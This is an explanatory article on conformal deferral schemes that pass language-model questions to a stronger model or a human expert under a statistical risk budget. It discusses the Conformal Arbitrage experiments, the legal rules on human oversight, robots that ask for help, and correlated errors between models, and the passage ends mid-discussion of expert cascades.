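# A human expert as the fallback for a language model: deferral under a statistical risk guarantee

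## How the two-model deferral scheme works

In deferral, an automated system answers some cases and passes the rest to a second judge. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject a case instead of classifying it, and how its error rate trades off against its rejection rate. A question-answering service faces a similar choice with every question. If a cheap model answers everything, its mistakes reach the user, but having a more careful judge answer everything makes the service slow or expensive. Most practical designs therefore send only some questions to the second judge, and their designers have to decide which questions to send and who that judge should be.

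*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, proposes a method for deciding which questions a model should pass on. A model called the Primary sees every question first and answers alone when it is confident enough. The remaining questions go to the Guardian, which is more conservative. In the paper's tests of cost against accuracy, the Guardian was a larger model, but the paper also allows for a human domain expert in that role. The method needs only a score for each possible answer from the Primary and the Guardian, so it works with commercial models whose internals the operator cannot see.

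A threshold λ determines which questions the Primary passes on. The operator chooses a risk budget α, the largest average loss the service may incur, and a statistical procedure then finds λ from past questions.

### One question from start to finish

TruthfulQA is a set of test questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. One of them, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, asks whether tap water is safe to drink, and offers three answers: no, it depends on where you are, and yes. The benchmark counts the middle one as correct. Suppose that the Primary and the Guardian score the options as follows (the numbers are invented):

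| Option | Primary's score | Score gap | Guardian's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No, it is unsafe | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B. It depends on where you are | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| C. Yes, it is safe | 0.45 | (top) | 0.20 |

The score gap is the Primary's score for its top option, here C, minus its score for another option. The shortlist contains the top option and every other option whose gap is at most λ.

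With λ at 0.02, only C is on the shortlist. The Primary answers "yes", and that answer, which is wrong in this case, is released without the question going to the Guardian. With λ at 0.10, B and C are both on the shortlist, so the question goes to the Guardian, which picks B. With λ at 0.40, all three options are on the shortlist, and the Guardian picks B again.

The threshold λ applies to the top score's lead over the other scores, not to the top score itself. With λ at 0.10, a Primary that gave one option 0.40 and three others 0.20 each would answer alone, even though it would be far from certain. λ also determines which questions the Guardian receives and which options it may choose from. If A had been the right answer, a threshold of 0.10 would have sent the question to the Guardian with the right answer removed from the options.

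### The guardrail loss

To choose λ sensibly the operator needs a measure of the harm a low threshold does. Overman and Bayati use the guardrail loss, which is how much worse, by the Guardian's scores, the best option on the shortlist is than the best option overall:

guardrail loss = (Guardian's highest score over all options) − (Guardian's highest score over the shortlist)

In the tap-water example, the Guardian scores B highest, at 0.70. When the shortlist holds only C, the loss is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Once λ reaches 0.05, B is on the shortlist and the loss drops to zero.

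This loss never increases as λ grows, because a higher threshold only adds options to the shortlist, and the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best in any subset. When λ is at least as large as the widest score gap, the shortlist contains every option and the loss is zero. The same loss applies to the answer the user receives, which is the only option on the shortlist or, if there are several, the one the Guardian ranks highest.

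A loss based on whether the final answer is true can rise with λ. If the Primary is right on a question and the Guardian is wrong, the user gets the right answer at a low threshold but the wrong one at a higher threshold, where the question goes to the Guardian. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which supplies the calibration procedure, shows that the procedure fails for losses that can rise in this way. It constructs cases in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the budget. Scoring the shortlist by the Guardian's own opinion avoids this problem, but the loss then measures departure from the Guardian rather than from the truth.

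### Choosing the threshold

Conformal risk control is a method that uses a calibration set to choose a threshold whose expected loss on a new case is at most α. Here the calibration set consists of past questions for which both the Primary and the Guardian have scored every option. For any candidate λ the operator can then work out what the guardrail loss would have been on each of those questions, and take the average. For losses between 0 and 1 the rule is to take the smallest λ for which

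(n/(n+1)) × average loss + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions. The left-hand side is easiest to read as an average over n + 1 questions: the n in the calibration set, plus one that has not arrived yet. The factor n/(n+1) gives the known questions their share of that larger average. The term 1/(n+1) is the share of the unknown question, on the pessimistic assumption that its loss will be 1, the worst possible. The rule takes the smallest qualifying λ because every increase in λ can only send more questions to the Guardian.

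With 400 calibration questions, the correction is slight. If each loss is either 0 or 1 and α is 0.10, the rule allows a loss on 39 of the 400 questions, compared with 40 for an uncorrected average. At α = 0.05, it allows 19. With very few questions, the correction can rule out every threshold. With eight, for example, the last term is 1/9, which exceeds a budget of 0.10. The convention is then to use the most conservative setting, which here puts every option on every shortlist and sends every question to the Guardian.

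The rule's guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the same method to control systems, defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Shuffling a set of questions, calibrating on the first 400 and applying the rule to the next one meets this condition, because that question was equally likely to land in any other position. The condition may fail if the calibration questions come from last year and the service has since opened to a new group of users.

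Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that relies on exchangeability. Suppose the losses of all n + 1 questions were known, including the new one, and let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which their average is at most α. The actual rule uses the worst-case value for the new question's unknown loss, so the threshold λ it chooses is never below λ′. Since the loss does not rise with the threshold, the new question's loss at λ is no higher than at λ′. The value of λ′ depends only on which n + 1 questions there are, not on their order, and the new question is equally likely to be any one of them. Its expected loss at λ′ therefore equals the average of the whole group, which is at most α.

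The scheme guarantees that the expected guardrail loss on a new question is at most α. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, this expectation is taken over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new question. An unlucky calibration set can therefore yield a threshold that is somewhat too low, and the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. It also applies to all questions taken together, both those the Primary answers alone and those it passes on.

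The risk guarantee holds even if the Primary's scores are not accurate as probabilities, though the system defers more cases when the scores are a poor guide to the Primary's reliability. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) class the scheme among methods that need a fixed, exchangeable calibration set and so do not suit a model that keeps learning while in use. Using a human as the Guardian raises separate difficulties.

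Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the rule's expected loss. If the questions are independent draws and the losses have no tendency to jump at particular values of λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n+1), which for 400 questions is within half a percentage point of the budget. Language models' scores tend to be round numbers, so the second condition is doubtful here and the gap may be larger. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) revises the rule to bring the risk closer to the budget. On an image-labelling task with 50 calibration points and a budget of 15%, the standard rule had a risk of 14.21% and the revised rule 14.95%, and the sets of candidate labels shrank by 17.2%. Nobody seems to have tried the revised rule on deferral, where the gain would be a lower threshold and fewer questions for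 the Guardian, though it would probably be small with several hundred calibration questions.

Overman and Bayati add an efficiency theorem, under which their rule comes within a term of order 1/n of the best rule that applies a single threshold to the Primary's score gap and stays within the budget. This comparison is narrow because it excludes any rule that considers the question's subject or the Guardian's strengths. The proof also has a gap, because it treats a bound that holds on average over calibration sets as though it held for each set. The guarantee on expected loss does not depend on this theorem. The later *CopRoute* (2026) extends the setting from two models to many. It calibrates how many models in a pool to call in order to bound the chance that none of them has the right answer.

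### The TruthfulQA experiment

The main test of the scheme measures the trade-off between cost and accuracy. It is based on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. When models and people had to write their own answers, the best model of the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, and one person with internet access answered 94% of a sample truthfully. Overman and Bayati used a multiple-choice version with 684 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Their Primary was GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and their Guardian was the full-sized GPT-4.1, which cost about nineteen times as much per question.

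Both models were told to give each option a confidence score from 0 to 1 and nothing else. The researchers then rescaled the four scores to sum to one. If a reply was unreadable, they gave all four options equal scores. When the unreadable reply comes from the Primary, the gaps between its scores are zero, so the question goes to the Guardian at any threshold.

The loss uses simplified Guardian scores, in which the Guardian's top option counts as 1 if it is correct and everything else counts as 0. A question therefore has a loss of 1 when the Guardian would have answered correctly but the right answer is missing from the shortlist. When the Guardian would have been wrong, the loss is 0 at every threshold. This makes α the largest expected drop in accuracy compared with sending every question to the Guardian.

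In each of 30 trials, they drew 400 questions at random for calibration, chose λ from a grid in steps of 0.01, and tested on the other 284. The table gives the averages. Its last column compares the scheme with a router that sends questions to the two models at random, in proportions that make the average cost the same.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Deferral rate | Accuracy against random routing at equal cost |
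|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.559 | $0.032 | 0% | – |
| α = 0.25 | 0.621 | $0.188 | 27.7% | −1.1 points |
| α = 0.10 | 0.766 | $0.407 | 62.1% | +3.1 points |
| α = 0.05 | 0.806 | $0.521 | 78.9% | +1.6 points |
| Guardian alone | 0.833 | $0.620 | 100% | – |

The loss stayed within the budget at every level. With α at 0.10, accuracy fell to 0.766, while the budget allowed a fall to 0.733. Much of the difference probably comes from questions that the Primary got right and the Guardian would have got wrong, since these raise accuracy without affecting the loss. The combined system's error rate can exceed the budget because the Guardian also makes mistakes. The Guardian alone missed about one question in six, and the combined system at α = 0.05 missed about one in five.

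Meeting these budgets required a lot of deferral. At α = 0.05, the average threshold was 0.867, so the Primary could answer alone only when it put nearly all of its confidence on one option. It deferred almost four in five questions to the Guardian, and the scheme saved about 16% compared with using the Guardian for everything. At α = 0.10, it saved about a third.

Comparing the calibrated rule with random routing tests whether the score gap carries useful information, since sending fewer questions to the expensive model saves money however they are chosen. The calibrated rule was more accurate at four of the five budgets tested, by 1.6 to 3.1 points. At α = 0.25, random routing was more accurate. A likely reason is that a low threshold leaves short shortlists, which often omit the right answer, whereas a randomly routed question reaches the Guardian with all its options intact. The calibrated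 rule's gains are modest relative to the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of roughly two points. The 30 splits also draw on the same 684 questions, so they are far from independent.

A second benchmark, MMLU, gave a similar but weaker result. It covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, and Overman and Bayati ran the same two models on balanced samples of 1,000 questions. At α = 0.10, the scheme reached an accuracy of 0.753, against 0.828 for the Guardian alone, and deferred 55.8% of the questions. It beat random routing by 1.8 points at this α but trailed it by half a point at both 0.25 and 0.05. They suggest that the result was weaker because difficulty varies more across subjects in MMLU.

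A model that sees all of a TruthfulQA question's options at once can also sometimes guess the answer by picking the odd one out, because several wrong options may paraphrase one another. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, describes this problem and recommends a version with two options per question. It reports that models performed very similarly on both versions and concludes that earlier results are probably sound.

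OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 targets coding for developers*. Later models have since surpassed the ones used here. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and has since announced that GPT-4.1 will follow on 14 January 2027. The calibration rule works the same way with any pair of models, but the deferral rates in the table do not apply to other pairs, because they depend heavily on how good the Primary is. When Overman and Bayati replaced GPT-4.1 nano with the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 0.774 alone, 23.9% of the questions went to the Guardian at a budget of 0.05, instead of 78.9%, and accuracy was 0.816.

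## The case for an expert as the Guardian

Overman and Bayati suggest giving the Guardian's role to a human expert. The best argument for this is that the guardrail loss measures departure from whoever holds the role, and operators often want agreement with an expert but have little reason to care about agreeing with GPT-4.1 for its own sake. Suppose a hospital pharmacist answers every question from the wards, and the hospital wants a model to take over the easy ones. The hospital will want to know how often the wards would get an answer different from the pharmacist's, which the guardrail loss measures directly when the pharmacist is the Guardian.

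Many fields also have no answer key. Overman and Bayati could check GPT-4.1's answers against the ones TruthfulQA counts as correct, but nobody can look up whether a contract clause is too vague to sign, or whether a set of symptoms justifies a same-day appointment. The nearest substitute is the judgement of an experienced lawyer or nurse. A model's judgement could replace theirs only after someone had shown that the two usually agree, which itself requires expert labels.

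An expert may also know things the prompt leaves out. State Senator Becker, who wrote a Californian law on AI in health insurance, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history and needs, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. A stronger model as the Guardian would still lack this information if it read the same prompt as the Primary.

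But the expert can supply a missing fact only on questions that reach them. If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache and does not mention having kidney disease, the Primary may be confident enough to answer alone, and the doctor who knows about the kidneys never sees the question. The expert helps more when the prompt is visibly incomplete, as when someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter. Calibration picks up some of the hidden cases. If the doctor labels past questions with the patients' records open, the doctor will sometimes choose an option that the Primary scored very low, and enough such questions will raise the threshold.

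### Rules that call for a human decision

The law requires some operators to use a human expert as the fallback. The EU's AI Act requires something weaker in most cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

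Neither article generally requires a person to decide each case. A deferral scheme could therefore probably comply, but the threshold alone would not be enough, because the overseers would also need a way to catch and reverse released answers. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and the requirement is disproportionate under the law. Where this rule applies, the deferral rate has to be 100%.

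These articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk under the product laws listed in Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems on the market by the new dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

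Senator Becker's law, SB 1120, comes much closer to requiring an expert as Guardian. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law, and covers health insurers that use software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, the software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. When an insurer refuses a request, its written notice to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the responsible professional, who must be a person however accurate the model is.

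A score-gap threshold alone would break this law, because a Primary that scored "deny" far above "approve" would issue a denial that no physician had seen. The insurer would also need a rule that sends a request to a physician, with all the options restored, whenever the Primary's top option is not approval. This rule would not weaken the risk guarantee, because a question that reaches the Guardian with every option intact has a guardrail loss of zero. The threshold would then decide only which approvals the Primary may issue alone. Even those approvals may be unlawful. The law appears to let an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests, but its sentence about who may determine medical necessity is not limited to refusals.

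The legal argument does not depend on the expert being more accurate than a model, so better models will not weaken it unless legislators change the rules.

### From one choice to a threshold

Experts rarely think in scores, but they can usually name the best option. The operator can score that option 1 and all the others 0. The Guardian's highest score over all options is then always 1, and its highest score over the shortlist is 1 if the shortlist includes the expert's choice and 0 otherwise. The guardrail loss is therefore 1 if the expert's choice is missing from the shortlist and 0 otherwise.

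Each calibration question therefore reduces to a single number, s, which is the Primary's score for its top option minus its score for the expert's choice. If the two choices agree, s is zero. If the Primary gave its top option 0.60 and the expert's choice 0.22, s is 0.38. The question counts as a miss at any threshold below s.

If k of the n calibration questions are misses at some threshold, the average loss is k/n, and the calibration rule simplifies to

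(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, or k ≤ α(n + 1) − 1

The operator wants the smallest λ that leaves no more than this number of gaps above it. With the n gaps in order from smallest to largest, that λ is the gap in position

(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number

Statisticians call a value picked by its position in a sorted list an order statistic. The operator can find this one with a spreadsheet.

In an invented example with 19 calibration questions and a risk budget of 0.10, the rule allows at most one miss, since k ≤ 0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1. The expert agrees with the Primary on 11 of the questions, and the gaps on the other eight are 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.64. The threshold λ is the 18th smallest gap (0.90 × 20 = 18), which is 0.38. Only the question with the gap of 0.64 is then a miss, and (1 + 1)/20 is exactly 0.10. Any lower threshold would give at least two misses and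 raise (k + 1)/20 to at least 0.15. With a budget of 0.20 the threshold would be the 16th smallest gap, 0.22, and with a budget of 0.05 it would be the largest, 0.64.

With this scoring, the guarantee also has a simpler proof than the general one. If a new question is added to the 19, all 20 questions are exchangeable, and no two gaps are equal, then the new gap is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th smallest. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the old gaps only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Ties can only lower this probability.

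The expert's labels fix λ, and they affect which questions the expert later receives only through λ. A question goes to the expert when the Primary's second choice is within λ of its first, whatever the expert would think of either. Once λ is fixed, the operator can therefore estimate the deferral rate from ordinary logs that no expert has labelled.

If the expert had agreed with the Primary on 18 of the 19 questions, the 18th smallest gap would have been zero, and the Primary would have answered everything alone except exact ties. The scheme brings in the expert only when the Primary's top choice differs from the expert's more often than the budget allows.

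This scoring fails when the expert thinks none of the options is right. If every option scores 0, the loss is 0 at any threshold, and the question counts as harmless even if the Primary would have released a bad answer. Adding "none of these" as an option for both the Primary and the expert fixes this.

### How many questions the expert must label

The number of misses allowed cannot be negative, so α(n + 1) has to be at least 1. This gives a minimum calibration set of

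n ≥ 1/α − 1

An operator therefore needs at least 9 expert-labelled questions for a risk budget of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, every question has to go to the expert.

The minimum is a poor size in practice. With a 5% budget, a set of 19 questions allows no misses, so λ is the largest gap in the set. If the expert chose something the Primary had almost ruled out on even one of those questions, nearly everything would then go to the expert.

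Small calibration sets also make the result depend heavily on luck, because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. In the 19-question example, if the gaps vary continuously, about one calibration set in twelve gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 20%, by a binomial calculation. With several hundred questions, the true miss rate varies much less from one calibration set to another, but each additional label takes expert time.

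### What the guarantee promises

With this scoring, the expected guardrail loss is the chance that the expert's choice is missing from the shortlist. If the shortlist includes that choice, the user gets it, provided the expert would choose the same answer from the shortlist as from the full list. So, on average over calibration sets, at most a share α of users get an answer other than the one this expert would have given.

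The guarantee limits how far the system falls short of always asking the expert, but it does not limit the system's error rate to α. The system can give a wrong answer only if the expert's answer is wrong or the system's answer differs from it, so its error rate is at most the expert's error rate plus α. If the expert is wrong on 8% of questions and α is 10%, the system is wrong on at most 18%.

The scoring that Overman and Bayati used on TruthfulQA, which does not penalize departures from a mistaken Guardian, also works with a human Guardian if the operator knows the right answers to the calibration questions. This scoring can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, and the expert sees no more questions than before. It is not an option for a service meant only to reproduce the expert's judgement, because the expert's choice then counts as correct.

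### A rule in place of a safety judge

Overman and Bayati did not test the scheme with a person. In their closest experiment, on balancing helpfulness and safety, a fixed rule stood in for a human safety judge. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of about 90,000 prompts with two replies each. Its labels show which reply is more helpful, which is safer, and how severe each reply's safety violation is, from 0 to 3. They kept the 3,552 prompts where the two replies differed in severity and the more helpful reply was the less safe one.

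GPT-4.1 was the Primary, instructed to score each reply for helpfulness and ignore safety. The Guardian always chose the less severe reply. Since there were only two replies, the shortlist held one or both, and deferral always led to the less severe one. The table gives averages over 30 trials, each with 500 prompts for calibration and another 500 for testing. Severity loss is how many points more severe the chosen reply is than the less severe reply. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of prompts an operator would have to defer at random to reach the same severity loss.

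| Policy | Deferral rate | Severity loss | Chose the more helpful reply | Random deferral for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0% | 0.676 | 51.9% | – |
| α = 0.60 | 19.0% | 0.571 | 47.5% | 15.5% |
| α = 0.30 | 71.7% | 0.245 | 32.5% | 63.8% |
| α = 0.10 | 91.8% | 0.080 | 21.4% | 88.2% |
| Guardian alone | 100% | 0 | 15.6% | – |

It is unclear which loss the researchers calibrated. They describe a Guardian that scores the less severe reply 1 and the other 0, as for an expert's single choice. A budget of 0.60 would then allow the more severe reply on 60% of prompts. But the Primary alone probably chose the more severe reply on only about half of them. It chose the more helpful reply on 51.9%, and the researchers had tried to select prompts where the more helpful reply was the less safe one. With the loss already under budget, the rule would have set λ at or near zero and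 deferred almost nothing, but the actual deferral rate was 19.0%.

The selection was evidently imperfect, since the less severe reply was also the more helpful one on 15.6% of prompts, where the safety and severity labels presumably disagree. Even so, the 0/1 loss would have exceeded 0.60 only if the Primary had chosen the less helpful reply on more than about three-quarters of those prompts. That seems unlikely for a model that scores helpfulness.

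The results fit better if the researchers calibrated the difference in severity itself. The average difference is slightly below the budget at all six levels they tested, and their appendix states the guarantee in terms of that difference. The budgets of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would then be points on the severity scale rather than shares of prompts.

A loss that can reach 3 needs a larger safety margin in the calibration rule. The last term of the general rule is B/(n+1), where B is the worst possible loss, but Overman and Bayati's version for their scheme has 1 in place of B. With 500 calibration prompts and α = 0.10, the general rule allows a total of 47 points of excess severity, and their version allows 49. If they used the smaller term, the formal guarantee does not quite cover this experiment, but the numbers would hardly change.

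The last column of the table is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a human judge. Every deferred prompt has a severity loss of zero and a randomly released one averages 0.676, so deferring 63.8% of prompts at random would have lowered the average to 0.245. The calibrated rule had to defer 71.7% to reach the same average, probably because a small score gap reflected the Primary's doubt about which reply was more helpful, which had little to do with which was more harmful. For the same severity loss, the calibrated rule did choose the more helpful reply more often than random routing, by 3.7 percentage points at α = 0.30, 1.2 at 0.60 and 1.5 at 0.10. That is a clear gain when the Guardian is a rule that costs nothing to run, but with a human Guardian the operator would have to pay for extra reviews to get it.

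### Robots that ask a person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, an earlier system designed from the start with a person as the fallback. It is for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo keeps those above a calibrated cut-off. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose among them. The person can halt the robot if the right action is missing, or describe the right action if the fifth choice is correct.

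KnowNo applies its cut-off to each option's own score, while Conformal Arbitrage applies it to the option's distance from the top score. Both set the cut-off by the same counting method. For each calibration example, Ren and colleagues take one minus the score of the right action, then sort the results and use the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. They used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks, or some 14 seconds each. Labels from a medical or legal expert would take longer and cost more.

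Their guarantee holds for at least 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn, rather than on average over all of them. They achieve this by calibrating to a stricter budget than the one they want to meet. With 400 examples and a 15% budget, this allows about 43 misses, while the averaged guarantee would allow 59. It also raises the minimum number of labels from 19 to 90 for a 5% budget and from 99 to 459 for a 1% budget. An operator who will calibrate once and then run the service for months has good reason to prefer this stronger guarantee.

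In the most realistic test, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85%. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some could lead to unsafe actions, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo raised the share of correct plans from 62% without help to 87%, with the robot asking a person for help on 67% of tasks. A simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level, needed help on 81% of tasks for the same planning success. With KnowNo, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee does not cover.

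A weaker model made more work for the person. When Ren and colleagues repeated the planning part of this test with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, planning success stayed at 87% but the share of tasks that needed help rose to 86%. Requests for help were also frequent in longer tasks. A robot arm sorting toy food over several steps asked for help on 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. Its planning success was 76% with help and 41% without, against a target of 75%.

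KnowNo provides the strongest support here for the argument from missing facts. In the sorting test, the researchers simulated a person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but told the model only some of these preferences. In another test, the instruction was to put a yellow block next to a green bowl, but the person giving it had a particular side in mind. A more capable model could not have worked out the side from the instruction, though it might have been better at noticing that it needed to ask.

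Ren and colleagues assume that the person gives the right answer, and they leave human error to future work. The assumption is reasonable for their tasks, because the person who gives an instruction is the authority on what it means. But a doctor or lawyer who answers questions about the world can be wrong about the facts.

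## The case for a model as the Guardian, with the expert last

A human Guardian can be wrong, and is also slow, expensive and often busy. A stronger model replies within seconds, or within a minute or two on hard problems. In Overman and Bayati's TruthfulQA test, GPT-4.1 could answer a thousand questions for 62 cents. A model's accuracy also does not decline over hours of work.

A model scores every option, whereas an expert usually names one. With graded scores, the guardrail loss can be smaller for a near miss than for a serious error. If the Guardian scores two treatments 0.46 and 0.44, a shortlist that includes the second but not the first has a loss of 0.02. If an expert slightly preferred the first treatment and the operator scored that choice 1 and the other 0, the same shortlist would have a loss of 1.

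Using a model also makes calibration easier, because it can score several thousand past questions overnight. With that many questions, the threshold depends much less on chance, and the operator can recalibrate whenever the mix of questions changes.

In this design, people still label some questions to measure how often the Guardian is right. They also check a sample of the answers users receive and answer the questions the models cannot settle.

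### Errors that both models make

The main objection is that the Guardian may make the same mistakes as the Primary. Suppose both models have learned an outdated dose limit for a drug. The Primary scores the old limit far above the other options and answers without deferring. The Guardian also scores the old limit highest, so the guardrail loss is zero. Any such questions in the calibration set count as successes at every threshold.

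Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers.

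More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting doesn't show which model is right.

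Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead people as well as models. An expert Guardian would then share some of the Primary's errors, though none of these studies measured how many.

The usual reply is to take the Primary and the Guardian from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 open-weight models from five families. Each model judged whether fixed claims were true, and they counted how often two models both accepted a false one. For this comparison they used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type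 of probe and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Their formula for the share of false claims that both models accept explains why:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them when the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Halving the Guardian's error rate to 10% while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers the shared error rate to 6.3%. The shared error rate can never exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. An operator should therefore usually choose the most accurate Guardian, even if it comes from the same developer as the Primary.

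The scheme's guarantee holds even if the Guardian and the Primary make the same errors. When the Guardian's top choice is scored 1 and the rest 0, the limit on the system's error rate is the Guardian's error rate plus α, as it is with an expert. But the Guardian's error rate is hard to measure. Agreement with the Primary is poor evidence of accuracy, because Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. Kim and colleagues showed that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The operator therefore needs some questions whose answers people have checked.

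Adding more models is a poor substitute for those labels. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a partial check that needs no labels. The operator gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72." If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would with the outdated dose limit.

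Putting an expert last does not solve this problem either, because the expert sees only the questions the models are unsure about. In a test on 200 X-ray cases, several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A rule based on confidence would have released those answers. To find such errors, experts have to check a random sample of released answers. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among released answers is below about 1%.

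### A small model, a larger model, then an expert

Three recent systems use a human expert as the fallback for two models, or for one model that reasons at length. None was tested with real experts. The researchers assumed that the expert is always right, so questions sent to the expert never counted as errors.

The first is a cascade, a chain in which each member passes on the cases it cannot settle. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, NeurIPS 2025) presents it. A small base model answers first, and a verifier then estimates whether the answer is correct. The verifier may be the base model itself or the larger model, since checking an answer with the larger model costs much less than writing one with it. The verifier replies yes or no, and the system uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the estimate.

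A statistical model fitted to 100 labelled questions converts this probability into two numbers. Confidence is the estimated chance that the answer is correct, and uncertainty is the standard deviation of that estimate. Fanconi and van der Schaar give the following rule:

- If the base model's confidence is above one threshold and its uncertainty is below another, its answer stands.
- If the base model's confidence is too low, the larger model answers, provided that its own uncertainty is below a third threshold.
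- Otherwise the expert answers.

Oddly, the rule requires low uncertainty for the larger model to answer, but not high confidence. If the system is quite sure that the larger model has a 50% chance of being right, the larger model answers and the expert never sees the question.

The thresholds are meant to minimise a quantity called the system risk:

system risk = P(a model answers and is wrong) + w₁ × expected computing cost + w₂ × P(the expert answers)

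The weights w₁ and w₂ put computing and the expert's time on the same scale as errors. The experiments set w₂ at 0.1, so asking the expert counts a tenth as much as a wrong answer. If computing were ignored, asking the expert would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a model error was above 10%. This objective does not keep the error rate below a fixed limit, so an operator who needs one would have to add a calibration step.

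The system adjusts its thresholds as it runs, using the expert's answers as feedback. It gets this feedback only on questions that reached the expert, so it cannot learn from a confident error that went straight to the user.

The detailed results come from an earlier workshop version, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. Its main experiments used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Two of the four tests were medical: MedQA, from US medical board exams, and MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams.

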